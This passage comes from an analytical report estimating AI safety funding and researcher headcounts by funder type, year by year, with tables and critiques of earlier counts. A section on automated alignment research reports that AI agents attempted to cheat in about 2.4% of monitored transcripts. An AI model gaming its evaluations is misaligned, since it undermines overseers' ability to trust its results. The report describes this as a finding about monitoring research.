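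Most of these projects concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids and other systems that have to cope with unexpected conditions. Judging by the published summaries, only two deal mainly with generative AI: a Harvard project on keeping systems like ChatGPT within their intended behaviour, and a project at UCLA and Illinois on checking their output. Two average projects would cost about $2 million, so less than a fifth of the round clearly meets the narrow definition of AI safety, and the rest meets the broad definition.

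Open Philanthropy nevertheless listed its $5 million under risks from advanced AI because the call for proposals covered systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, a central worry in alignment research. But that category reflects what Open Philanthropy hoped to support, and the list of projects is better evidence of what the money funded.

The programme has closed to new applicants, but researchers may still be spending its grants. Spread over three years, the first round comes to $3.6 million a year, of which about $2.7 million is government money if Open Philanthropy paid a quarter. The National Science Foundation doesn't seem to have issued a similar announcement for the second round, whose deadline was in January 2024. But it required every proposal title to begin with "SLES", so an analyst can look for those awards in its public database.

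A possible successor is AI Forge, which the foundation planned with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Granted AI, a grants directory, describes grants of roughly $750,000 to $3 million, for universities only, with a launch planned for summer 2026. The directory is weak evidence, and the programme was still collecting advice from universities in June, so none of this money belongs in a total yet.

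ARIA, the British agency that backs risky long-term projects, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Some teams would write formal languages for describing the world and defining what counts as safe. Others would develop a "gatekeeper" AI that used those languages, and apply it to problems such as balancing an energy grid.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and universities lead 16 of them, including one in Pisa and two in Tallinn. Nine more teams, two of them led from Oxford, worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

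The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency cancelled an £18 million award that would have paid a nonprofit to develop the machine learning. ARIA also dropped the next phase of the applied work, although existing projects could finish. It explained that AI had advanced faster than it projected, and that it no longer believed the most dangerous systems might be kept from open release. It now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce provably correct software, and on using those tools for cybersecurity.

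The headline figure is still £59 million, but it now covers different work. The theory projects fit the narrow definition reasonably well. Writing secure software and proving it correct is closer to ordinary cyber security, though checking code that AI agents write can count under the broad definition. The 2026 call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building software and £2 million to £3 million to a team attacking it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. At those rates, the cancelled £18 million would pay for about five building teams and one attacking team.

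ARIA doesn't appear to publish a yearly breakdown. If it spent the £59 million evenly over five years, the programme would cost about £12 million ($16 million) a year, and a narrow count of AI safety funding should include only part of that.

The Systemic Safety Grants, one of the AI Security Institute's smaller schemes, paid for research on protecting services and infrastructure that use AI, which mostly fits the broad definition. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data science centre at Cambridge, advertised 12-month grants of £200,000, run jointly with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* reports that the institute chose 20 projects, so the scheme cost about £4 million if each received the full amount.

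The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its grants run from £50,000 to £200,000, so it could support 25 to 100 projects. The topics include human oversight of AI, which fits the narrow definition, and protecting critical systems from failure, which mostly doesn't. Only money from the institute's partners would add to the government total, because the rest is already in the institute's core budget.

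Many of the grants from Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, go to academics. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (Schmidt Sciences, 2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating large AI models, an average of about $370,000 each. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the programme also included computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models, so a philanthropic grant can include in-kind support from a company.

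Schmidt Sciences ran two relevant calls for proposals in 2026. One, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and up to $5 million for larger ones, with decisions promised that summer. The other, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI models. The foundation doesn't appear to have published the winners of either. The $20 million that Manifund estimated for 2026 would cover only four projects at the $5 million limit.

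Schmidt Sciences also funds academics through AI2050, a fellowship programme about making AI beneficial by 2050. The 2025 cohort of 28 will share more than $18 million, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). The programme covers much more than safety, and counting all of this money as safety funding would nearly triple the foundation's figure for 2025.

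### Splitting the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the hardest of these programmes to assign to a single source, because governments, companies, charities and venture capital firms all pay into it. It launched with £15 million in July 2025 and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when the UK government announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each.

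Many of the grantees come from outside the usual AI safety groups. They include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and Stanford researchers trying to make model training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also won a grant.

The institute's guidance for applicants describes the fund as a coalition in which some funders accept applications from companies, and some may add their own scoring. Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while companies can receive investment in exchange for shares. Each agreement is between the recipient and "the funder(s)", so records of who paid for each project must exist, but the institute doesn't appear to have published them.

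The UK AI Security Institute names 15 partners. Adding the institute itself gives 16 backers:

| Type | Backers | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Government | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Canadian and Australian institutes | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | £5.6m from OpenAI, and up to £5m in credits from Amazon |
| Philanthropy | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |
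| Venture capital | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |
| Mixed | CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with public and private income | None |

The UK Government's launch announcement listed grants, computing and venture capital separately, and the guidance says the £15 million was available "for distribution to awarded research proposals". Both suggest that Amazon's credits came on top of the £15 million, but neither confirms it.

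The next table splits the £27 million in three ways. It assumes that the original backers added nothing after the launch, so the £6.4 million of the increase that didn't come from OpenAI came from the other new backers:

| Assumptions | Companies | Government | Philanthropy, venture capital and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments paid everything except OpenAI's gift | £5.6m | £21.4m | £0 |
| Governments paid 80% of the launch fund and philanthropy 20%, Amazon's credits were extra, and the five other new backers gave equal amounts | £6.9m | £13.3m | £6.8m |
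| The launch fund included £5m of Amazon credits, Microsoft gave the whole £6.4m, and governments paid half of the rest | £17.0m | £5.0m | £5.0m |

The top row is an upper limit on the government's share, since the charities presumably gave something. The middle row is the most plausible because a government institute leads the fund, but the 80% is a guess. The only firm result is that companies supplied at least a fifth of the fund. For a table of annual shares, it is safer to list OpenAI's £5.6 million under companies and the other £21.4 million as blended money.

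Adding the government part of the fund to a larger total could count some money twice, because the AI Security Institute's contribution is already in its core budget and the Canadian and Australian contributions may be in their institutes' budgets. Under the OECD's rules, the venture capital counts as the recipient company's own money, even if the company is a small start-up rather than a frontier lab.

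Projects generally last six to 24 months, and the fund normally pays monthly for work already done, so most of the £27 million will reach researchers in 2026 and 2027. Spread evenly over the two years, it comes to about $18 million a year, so even a large error in the split between years would barely change the overall shares for 2026.

The fund is closed to new applicants, but the UK AI Security Institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

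### How much academia contributes

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimates academic spending on AI safety at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The estimate is meant to cover work that the philanthropic totals miss, so it excludes research that effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy already support. It also excludes the cost of teaching and campuses, although foundations' totals often include training and office space.

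The high estimate is about 290 times the low one, mostly because of disagreement about whose work counts. The low estimate counts only academics connected with effective altruism, while the high one adds the safety contributions of everyone else in academia. McAleese's best guess, which he calls conservative, is $1 million a year, or $11 million in 2023 including the National Science Foundation's programme.

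That $11 million is too high for a narrow total. Removing Open Philanthropy's quarter from the foundation's planned $10 million for the year leaves $7.5 million. If only two of every 11 dollars went to narrow work, as the first round suggests, about $1.4 million of that counts, and adding $1 million for the rest of academia gives a 2023 total of $2.4 million. Under the broad definition, the full $7.5 million counts, but $1 million is much too low for the rest of academia.

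In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced £117 million for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of about seven priority areas. If the money were divided equally among them, that area would get about £17 million, or about £2 million ($2.8 million) a year over eight years. This one British programme would then exceed McAleese's best guess, though few of its students may work on severe risks.

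McAleese also cites an estimate that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement does. The argument is that universities do so much research on related subjects, such as robustness and making models easier to understand, that even a small fraction of its value is a large sum. The estimate depends almost entirely on the fraction chosen. If universities spent $1 billion a year on this research, their contribution would be $50 million at 5% and $1 million at 0.1%. Nobody has a good way to measure the right percentage, and research that makes ordinary systems more reliable may not help much with a system that deliberately evades its overseers.

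A university's own contribution is only part of any such figure. The calculation is

**academics × share of time on safety × yearly cost of each × share paid from the university's own income**

If 100 professors each spend a quarter of their time on AI safety and cost $300,000 a year with overheads, their safety work costs $7.5 million a year. If the state's general grant covers half of that, that half is government money under the OECD's rules, and only the remaining $3.75 million counts as university money.

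### Whether academic groups live on philanthropy

McAleese's low estimate rests partly on his belief that philanthropic funders pay for most of the academic safety groups he lists. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI supports him, since Open Philanthropy committed about $16.6 million to it in two grants. At other universities the picture is more mixed:

| University | Philanthropic grants | Government grants |
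|---|---|---|
| California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, about $16.6m; OpenAI's nonprofit, $950,000 | Part of two National Science Foundation projects |
| Carnegie Mellon | Schmidt Sciences; OpenAI's nonprofit, $950,000 | None in the programmes above |
| Illinois | Schmidt Sciences, for two professors | Part of two National Science Foundation projects |
| Oxford | Schmidt Sciences, for AI2050 fellowships | Two applied and three theory projects for ARIA |

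Adams (2025) reports the Illinois grants in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. The table omits Oxford's Fast Grant from OpenAI because its funder is unclear.

The claim looks right for groups founded to study risks from advanced AI, but wrong for academics who work on proofs and control systems, because governments pay for much of that research. The table may also overstate how mixed individual groups' funding is. Berkeley's National Science Foundation projects, for example, are about power systems and learning in unfamiliar environments, and neither is listed as a project of the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

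The table also relies on funders' announcements, so it misses general university support and unpublicised grants. The acknowledgements in a group's papers would be a better source, because researchers normally name their funders there. An analyst could count how many of a group's papers in a given year acknowledge funding from a foundation, a government or a company, though this would not show how much each funder paid.

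## Counting AI safety researchers by employer

When analysts can't find out what AI safety work costs, they often count the people who do it, because many organisations name their staff online even if they publish no accounts. They can then turn the headcount into a rough budget, as in the estimates for the labs.

Estimating spending from headcount is unreliable when the cost per person varies widely, as it does between the UK AI Security Institute (about $205,000 a year) and a frontier lab (about $960,000, excluding computing), or when salaries are a small part of the budget. A headcount also records only where researchers work, and someone other than their employer may pay for them.

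### The counts of 2022 and 2025

In 2022, Stephen McAleese, who wrote the funding overview, estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on AI safety, with 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work.

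To build the 2025 list, McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated web research tool, then visited their websites. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of researchers. For the frontier labs, he relied mainly on their research agendas and output, and tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

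McAleese fitted a curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year. He simplified by assuming that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so the model has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, when it was a new start-up. The 2022 model had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI that year, compared with about 50 in the new model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

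The growth rate since 2022 depends heavily on which starting figure an analyst uses:

| Starting figure for technical staff in 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded estimates | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| The sum of his 2022 list | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| The 2025 list, projected back with constant staff | 386 | 604 | 16% |

The projection puts 39% more people in 2022 than McAleese found in his count that year. Some of the difference comes from organisations he missed the first time, and some from the projection's assumption that organisations don't grow. The 2022 list included about 80 independent researchers, students and trainees, whom he identified mostly from a research forum, and the 2025 list has no such category. Without those 80, the number of technical staff at organisations roughly tripled in three years.

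Non-technical work appears to have grown fivefold, but part of the increase comes from better searching. Thirteen organizations on the 2025 list existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's non-technical list. They have 128 FTE, about a quarter of the non-technical staff on the 2025 list, and include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society.

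### Who employs them

The lists published with the 2025 post contain 604 technical FTE at organisations still operating and 489 non-technical FTE. (McAleese later found a few more non-technical organisations, which is how his total reached 500.) Sorting the entries by type of employer gives this split:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
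| Other companies | 73 | 0 | 73 | 7% |
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 254 | 316 | 570 | 52% |
| Governments | 51 | 100 | 151 | 14% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| **Total** | **604** | **489** | **1,093** | **100%** |

A few entries could fit in other categories. The government row includes two Chinese bodies that have close ties to the state and 15 FTE between them, and the university row includes a student group at Harvard. Moving these entries would change the shares by at most two percentage points.

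Of the 90 technical staff counted at frontier labs, 40 are at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. They make up 15% of the technical total, or 14% of the 645 McAleese first published. Several readers thought these numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating labs that had grown quickly, and that the count would leave out many people who sometimes work on safety.

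The labs publish no regular count of safety staff, so the figures are hard to check. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company closed it in May 2024, ten more than McAleese gives for all of OpenAI's technical safety work a year later. Many safety researchers left OpenAI in between, so both numbers could be right. But if the labs employ the 373 people Olson counted, plus the five at Meta, their share of the whole field rises from 10% to 28%. Some of her 373 may fall outside the narrow definition, so the true share is probably between 10% and 28%.

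Headcounts leave out much of the spending on AI safety. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute. At $205,000 each, they would cost about $15 million a year, less than a fifth of the institute's 2025 budget of $88 million. He probably missed many of the staff, and most of the money probably goes on computing, contractors and grants. Anthropic's 40 researchers would cost about $38 million at the rate used for the labs, while the company's computing for safety work in 2025 cost an estimated $230 million to $290 million.

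The same check is less clear for philanthropy. Foundations and private donors gave a corrected total of $507 million in 2025, or about $670,000 for each of the 759 people at nonprofits and universities. Few nonprofits or universities spend that much on a researcher. Much of the money was promised for later years, some of it paid for training and computing, and the headcount is probably too low, but the figures don't show how much each of these raises the per-person amount.

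### Errors in the list

The first version of the technical list twice listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30 FTE, and the total for all organisations, including closed ones, fell from 645 to 629.

Other entries are disputed. McAleese gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical FTE, but a member of the center estimated 18. He gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge 25 FTE, but someone who works there said it covers a very wide range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns risks from very advanced AI, which would be about 6 FTE. The same person expected other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, to be overcounted too. McAleese said he had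 guessed the fraction of each organisation's staff who work on safety and might have guessed too high.

If Google DeepMind has 40 people and the two university corrections are right, the labs gain 10 people and the universities lose 11. The total falls by only one, so the errors affect the split between employers more than the size of the field.

The European AI Office, with 50 FTE, is the largest entry among the non-technical bodies. The Commission's staffing plan implies about 28 people in the safety unit if all five units are the same size. The total could then be 50 only if about a fifth of the other staff also work on severe risks.

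China is the largest gap in the two lists, with only five entries and 45 FTE, or 4% of the total. The member of the Berkeley center who questioned its entry noted that many Chinese groups were absent, including some that describe their own work as AI safety. A list compiled mostly from English-language websites, LinkedIn and personal contacts was likely to miss them.

Because McAleese has revised past years upward, one reader suggested that the true current figure might be 50% to 100% higher, as his count may miss many people already working today. That would put technical staff in 2025 at roughly 900 to 1,200. This range is probably too high, because part of the revision came from assuming constant staff numbers, which raises the figures for past years but not the latest one. Another part came from newly found organisations, so the current count may also be missing some, and Chinese groups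 alone could add many more people.

### Safety work outside safety organisations

The most important criticism came from the same Berkeley researcher, who argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, a smaller group than people working on AI safety. Some researchers, especially in universities, spend nearly all their time on safety without calling themselves safety researchers or joining a safety group. Some employees of safety organisations do other work, but the Berkeley researcher expected the uncounted safety researchers to outnumber them.

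McAleese agreed. He said he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, and that his count would miss someone who splits their time between testing language models in general and developing new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category.

An extra category would help, but he would have to guess its size, and it would mostly add people at universities and companies. The 52% share for nonprofits is therefore too high as a description of everyone who works on safety. A count of researchers should exclude nonprofit staff who run the offices and payroll, but a count used to estimate funding should include them, because their salaries are part of what the work costs.

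### Counting publications instead

A count of papers includes work by researchers at any employer. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a machine learning model to identify AI safety articles among hundreds of millions of research papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the definition as very broad, covering many ideas linked to safety and security, and says the model sometimes includes papers that don't belong. ETO found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research, with 312% growth over the period.

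ETO has since extended the data to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, and Chinese authors to 6,772, or 12%. The total is therefore about 56,000 articles. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

China's share of the papers is three times its share of McAleese's headcount, even though the data cover only papers with an English title and abstract and so understate Chinese research. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third worldwide by number of articles, behind Carnegie Mellon, but neither has its own entry on his lists.

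Companies publish few of the articles in the ETO data. The ten most productive have at most 1,787 between them, about 3% of the total. They include IBM, Amazon and the German engineering firm Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. One reason is that the definition of AI safety includes a lot of research on the reliability of ordinary systems. Another is that a lab can publish a few long reports or keep its results private, so a large team can add almost nothing to the count. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to company spending.

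Estimating the number of researchers from the number of articles requires a guess about how long each article takes. If an article took half a person-year on average, 56,000 articles in six years would require about 4,700 FTE, more than four times McAleese's total for 2025. At a tenth of a person-year, they would require about 930. Most of these articles would not count under the narrow definition, so ETO's data are better evidence for a broad count, in which universities would be by far the largest employers.

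### When AI agents do the research

All these methods count only people, who did nearly all the research in 2022. By 2026, AI agents were doing part of it, and staff pages don't list them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate program, which scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The agents used the scores to plan further attempts and could see what the others had tried.

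A method's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between a model's starting point and a perfect result. The evaluation rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general tasks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents were not told about.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human proposals averaged 20%. This comparison is misleading because it sets the agents' best method against the average human proposal. The agents' best method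 was 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents had other advantages too. Unlike the researchers, they could test and revise their ideas. Their result was also the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably helped. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the test as a direct comparison.

The cost figures matter more for counting safety researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not including the chips for training the models, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. The 28 researchers had up to 224 hours between them, or 32 for each of the seven faults, the same total as five agents working for 6.4 hours each.

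| For each fault, on average | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | up to 32 | up to $4,800 |
| AI agents, until they passed the best human idea | 32 | about $130 |

In this narrow task, the agents needed about as many working hours as people did, at less than a thirtieth of the price. A count of full-time-equivalent staff would leave out the agents' work, and a count of spending would miss most of it.

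The gap grows quickly with scale. Chen and colleagues, whose study has three named authors, also ran 24 agents for a week on two much larger models. That is about 4,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

An agent-hour is still a poor substitute for a researcher's hour outside tasks like these. People had already defined the ten faults and built the benchmarks, so the agents had a clear score to improve, which much alignment research lacks. The agents also needed monitoring. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%), though a monitor of the same kind as the agents might miss some.

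Results on small models may not carry over to commercial ones either. The Decoder reported that nine agents outperformed a human team on an alignment task in an earlier Anthropic experiment, but the results disappeared in production. In the newer work, agents running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

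Counting AI agents in a headcount would require converting agent-hours to human hours, at a rate that would change with each new model and vary by task. It is more practical to record the cost of agents as computing spending, and the share of computing a lab devotes to safety may already include it. The headcount would then cover only people, and an analyst could no longer infer how much research a lab does from how many researchers it employs.

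## The shares year by year

Nobody has published a yearly split of AI safety funding among philanthropy, companies, government institutes and universities. A rough split is possible for selected years from 2015 to 2026, but the early years depend on estimates made at the time, which covered different things.

### Earlier estimates of the whole field

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, made the earliest of these estimates, which AI Impacts republished in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The charity estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 almost all the work happened at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford.

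The estimate added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out work on near-term AI policy, as well as computer science that might turn out to be relevant, such as software verification. It tried to count money in the year researchers spent it. For example, it assumed that the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016 and 31% in 2017.

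The estimate for companies multiplied a guess at the number of safety researchers by $300,000, which included overheads and computing. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents, and OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory at the time, had roughly one each. AI Impacts warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in this model, even if the research stayed the same.

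*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the 2017 figure as about $9 million, not $10.5 million. The difference probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The estimate assigned it $1 million for 2017, but only in the charts that broke down spending. Rationality training falls outside the narrow definition of AI safety, so the lower figure is better.

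The next estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), was $40 million for 2019. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, counted only donors who gave as part of effective altruism, so it excluded companies and governments. Most of the figure was an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019. 80,000 Hours guessed that other donors gave a total of $30 million to long-term causes, and divided that sum between the causes based on its impressions. It called the results "extremely rough".

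Because the $40 million is an average, it describes 2017 about as well as 2019. It also includes about $10 million a year for OpenAI, which had become partly a for-profit company by 2019. 80,000 Hours separately valued the labour of 430 committed effective altruists working on AI at $43 million a year. A funding total should leave this out because the $40 million probably already covered many of their salaries.

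The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The upper end fits the 80,000 Hours figure, but the lower end looks too low unless giving fell sharply when the OpenAI grant ended.

The last estimate shows how badly a forecast and a later count can both miss. A reader who commented on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* predicted $189 million for 2024, and McAleese later posted his own tally for that year:

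| Source | Reader's forecast | McAleese's tally |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80m | $63.6m |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20m | $13.2m |
| Future of Life Institute | $30m | $5m |
| AI companies' own teams | $30m | Not counted |
| UK taskforce | $20m | Not counted |
| US National Science Foundation | $5m | $10m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2m | $4m |
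| OpenAI's Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund | Not counted | $12.9m |
| Others | $2m | $2.5m |
| **Total** | **$189m** | **$111.2m** |

The forecast looks 70% too high, but $50 million of it covered companies and the British government, which the tally left out. Among the funders included in both, the forecast was furthest off for the Future of Life Institute, which the reader had already doubted would spend $30 million.

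The tally was also too low. Coefficient Giving has since put its 2024 commitments at $168 million. Using that figure in place of $63.6 million raises the tally to about $216 million, which is more than the forecast, not counting any company or government spending.

### A full calculation for 2023

The *Overview* has enough figures to work out shares for 2023. Its amounts for philanthropy add up to about $82 million: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and about $1 million each from members of the donor group Giving What We Can and from other individuals. It also lists $32 million from companies and $11 million from universities and the National Science Foundation.

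Of the $125 million total, philanthropy supplied 66%, companies 26% and universities 9%. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The total excludes the OpenAI Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund because neither paid any grants before 2024.

This calculation has no government institute in it, although Britain had announced £100 million for its taskforce that April. At the exchange rate of the time this was about $125 million, as much as everything else together. The result depends on how the money is divided between years:

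| Treatment of the £100m | Total for 2023 | Philanthropy | Companies | Universities and NSF | UK taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $125m | 66% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| All in 2023 | $250m | 33% | 13% | 4% | 50% |
| Spread over two financial years, so nine months fall in 2023 | $172m | 48% | 19% | 6% | 27% |
| $20m a year, as the reader assumed for 2024 | $145m | 57% | 22% | 8% | 14% |

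Counting all the money in 2023 makes the British government the field's largest funder that year, when the taskforce had only just begun to hire. Spreading it over two years is the most reasonable of the four options, but the resulting figure may still be too high because part of the money was for building up Britain's own AI capability.

The university figure also needs correcting, from $11 million to about $2.4 million, to fit the narrow definition and exclude Open Philanthropy's part of the National Science Foundation programme. With this change and the taskforce's funding spread over two years, the shares become 50% for philanthropy, 29% for the government institute, 20% for companies and 1% for universities and public grants. Philanthropy is still the largest source, but its share is down from two thirds.

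### The table

The next table applies the same approach to the other years, using the narrow definition. Each cell gives a low, a middle and a high value in millions of dollars.

| Year | Philanthropy | Companies | Government institutes | Public grants and universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.7 / 4.0 / 5.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 1.1 | 0 | Unknown |
| 2017 | 8 / 17 / 40 | 0.8 / 1.7 / 3.3 | 0 | Unknown |
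| 2019 | 30 / 40 / 50 | Unknown | 0 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 40 / 46 / 100 | Unknown | 0 | Unknown |
| 2023 | 79 / 82 / 156 | 19 / 32 / 79 | 20 / 47 / 63 | 1.6 / 2.4 / 72 |
| 2025 | 415 / 507 / 566 | 106 / 630 / 1,140 | 115 / 140 / 170 | 1 / 10 / 80 |
| 2026, expected | 1,300 / 1,600 / 1,850 | 360 / 1,800 / 2,500 | 115 / 140 / 165 | 1 / 10 / 95 |

**Philanthropy.** The 2015 and 2017 figures start from the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate. OpenAI's small safety team counts as philanthropy because OpenAI was a nonprofit in both years. For 2015, the low value is based on when researchers spent the Future of Life Institute's grants, and the high value on when the institute paid them out. For 2017, the middle value adds Open Philanthropy's $10 million for OpenAI, and the high value is the 80,000 Hours average. That average is also the middle value for 2019. The low value for 2019 excludes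 the OpenAI grant, and the high value is the top of Ord's range.

The *Overview* gives no Open Philanthropy total for 2021, but it says the foundation had spent about $336 million on AI safety in all. Subtracting the amounts for 2023 and 2024 and the OpenAI grant leaves $196 million, or about $33 million a year from 2017 to 2022. Adding average amounts for the two smaller funds and what MIRI could spend from its cryptocurrency gifts gives an estimate of $46 million for 2021. The true total could be quite different, because Open Philanthropy's giving varied so much from year to year. The high values for 2021 and 2023 assume that the *Overview* missed the same proportion of Open Philanthropy's grants as it did in 2024.

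For 2025, the middle value is the corrected $507 million and the high value is Manifund's total before corrections. For 2026, the middle value is Manifund's $1.85 billion without its $250 million forecast for the OpenAI Foundation, which has announced no round of model safety grants. The low values for both years spread Coefficient's commitments over two years. Both 2026 values depend on the funders giving as much as they expect to, which is far from certain.

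**Companies.** The 2015 and 2017 figures range from half to double the old estimate's amounts for Google's two laboratories. The high value for 2023 adds half a year of OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, using the lower interpretation of its size, although the team probably received less.

The low values for 2025 and 2026 count only staff, at $960,000 per person. They use the 110 people on McAleese's 2025 list for 2025 and the 373 that Olson counted in March 2026 for 2026. The middle values add Anthropic's estimated computing for safety and assume that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used half as much. The high values assume that each used as much as Anthropic, and use Olson's headcount for both years. No public figure supports the one-half assumption, and changing it could move the middle value for 2025 by $260 million in either direction.

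**Governments and universities.** Government institutes did not exist in the first four years of the table. The range for 2025 comes mostly from the European AI Office, whose budget covers much more than safety. The 2026 figures leave out Britain's extra £120 million. In the last column, the middle values count about half of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and the high values include the *Overview*'s upper estimate of $64 million for academic work. They leave out the non-company part of the Alignment Project, about $14 million a year, because some of it is already counted in other columns. Only the high value for 2026 includes it.

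Each share is a source's amount divided by the total for that year. The first figure in each cell uses the middle values. The low end of the range uses the lowest value for that source and the highest values for all the others, and the high end uses the reverse.

| Year | Philanthropy | Companies | Government institutes | Public grants and universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 88% (71–95%) | 12% (5–29%) | 0% | Unknown |
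| 2017 | 91% (71–98%) | 9% (2–29%) | 0% | Unknown |
| 2019 | 56–96% | 4–44% | 0% | Unknown |
| 2021 | 59–96% | 4–41% | 0% | Unknown |
| 2023 | 50% (27–79%) | 20% (6–44%) | 29% (6–39%) | 1% (0–38%) |
| 2025 | 39% (23–72%) | 49% (11–68%) | 11% (6–25%) | 1% (0–11%) |
| 2026, expected | 45% (32–80%) | 51% (15–64%) | 4% (3–9%) | under 1% (0–5%) |

The figures for 2015 to 2021 leave out public grants and university funding, which nobody has estimated for those years, so they overstate the shares from philanthropy and companies by an unknown amount. The ranges for 2019 and 2021 assume that company spending was between its 2017 and 2023 levels.

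The ends of the ranges are unlikely, since every error would have to go in the same direction. The middle values are also uncertain. For example, the middle company figure for 2025 is six times the low value and a little over half the high one.

### 2025 under different counts

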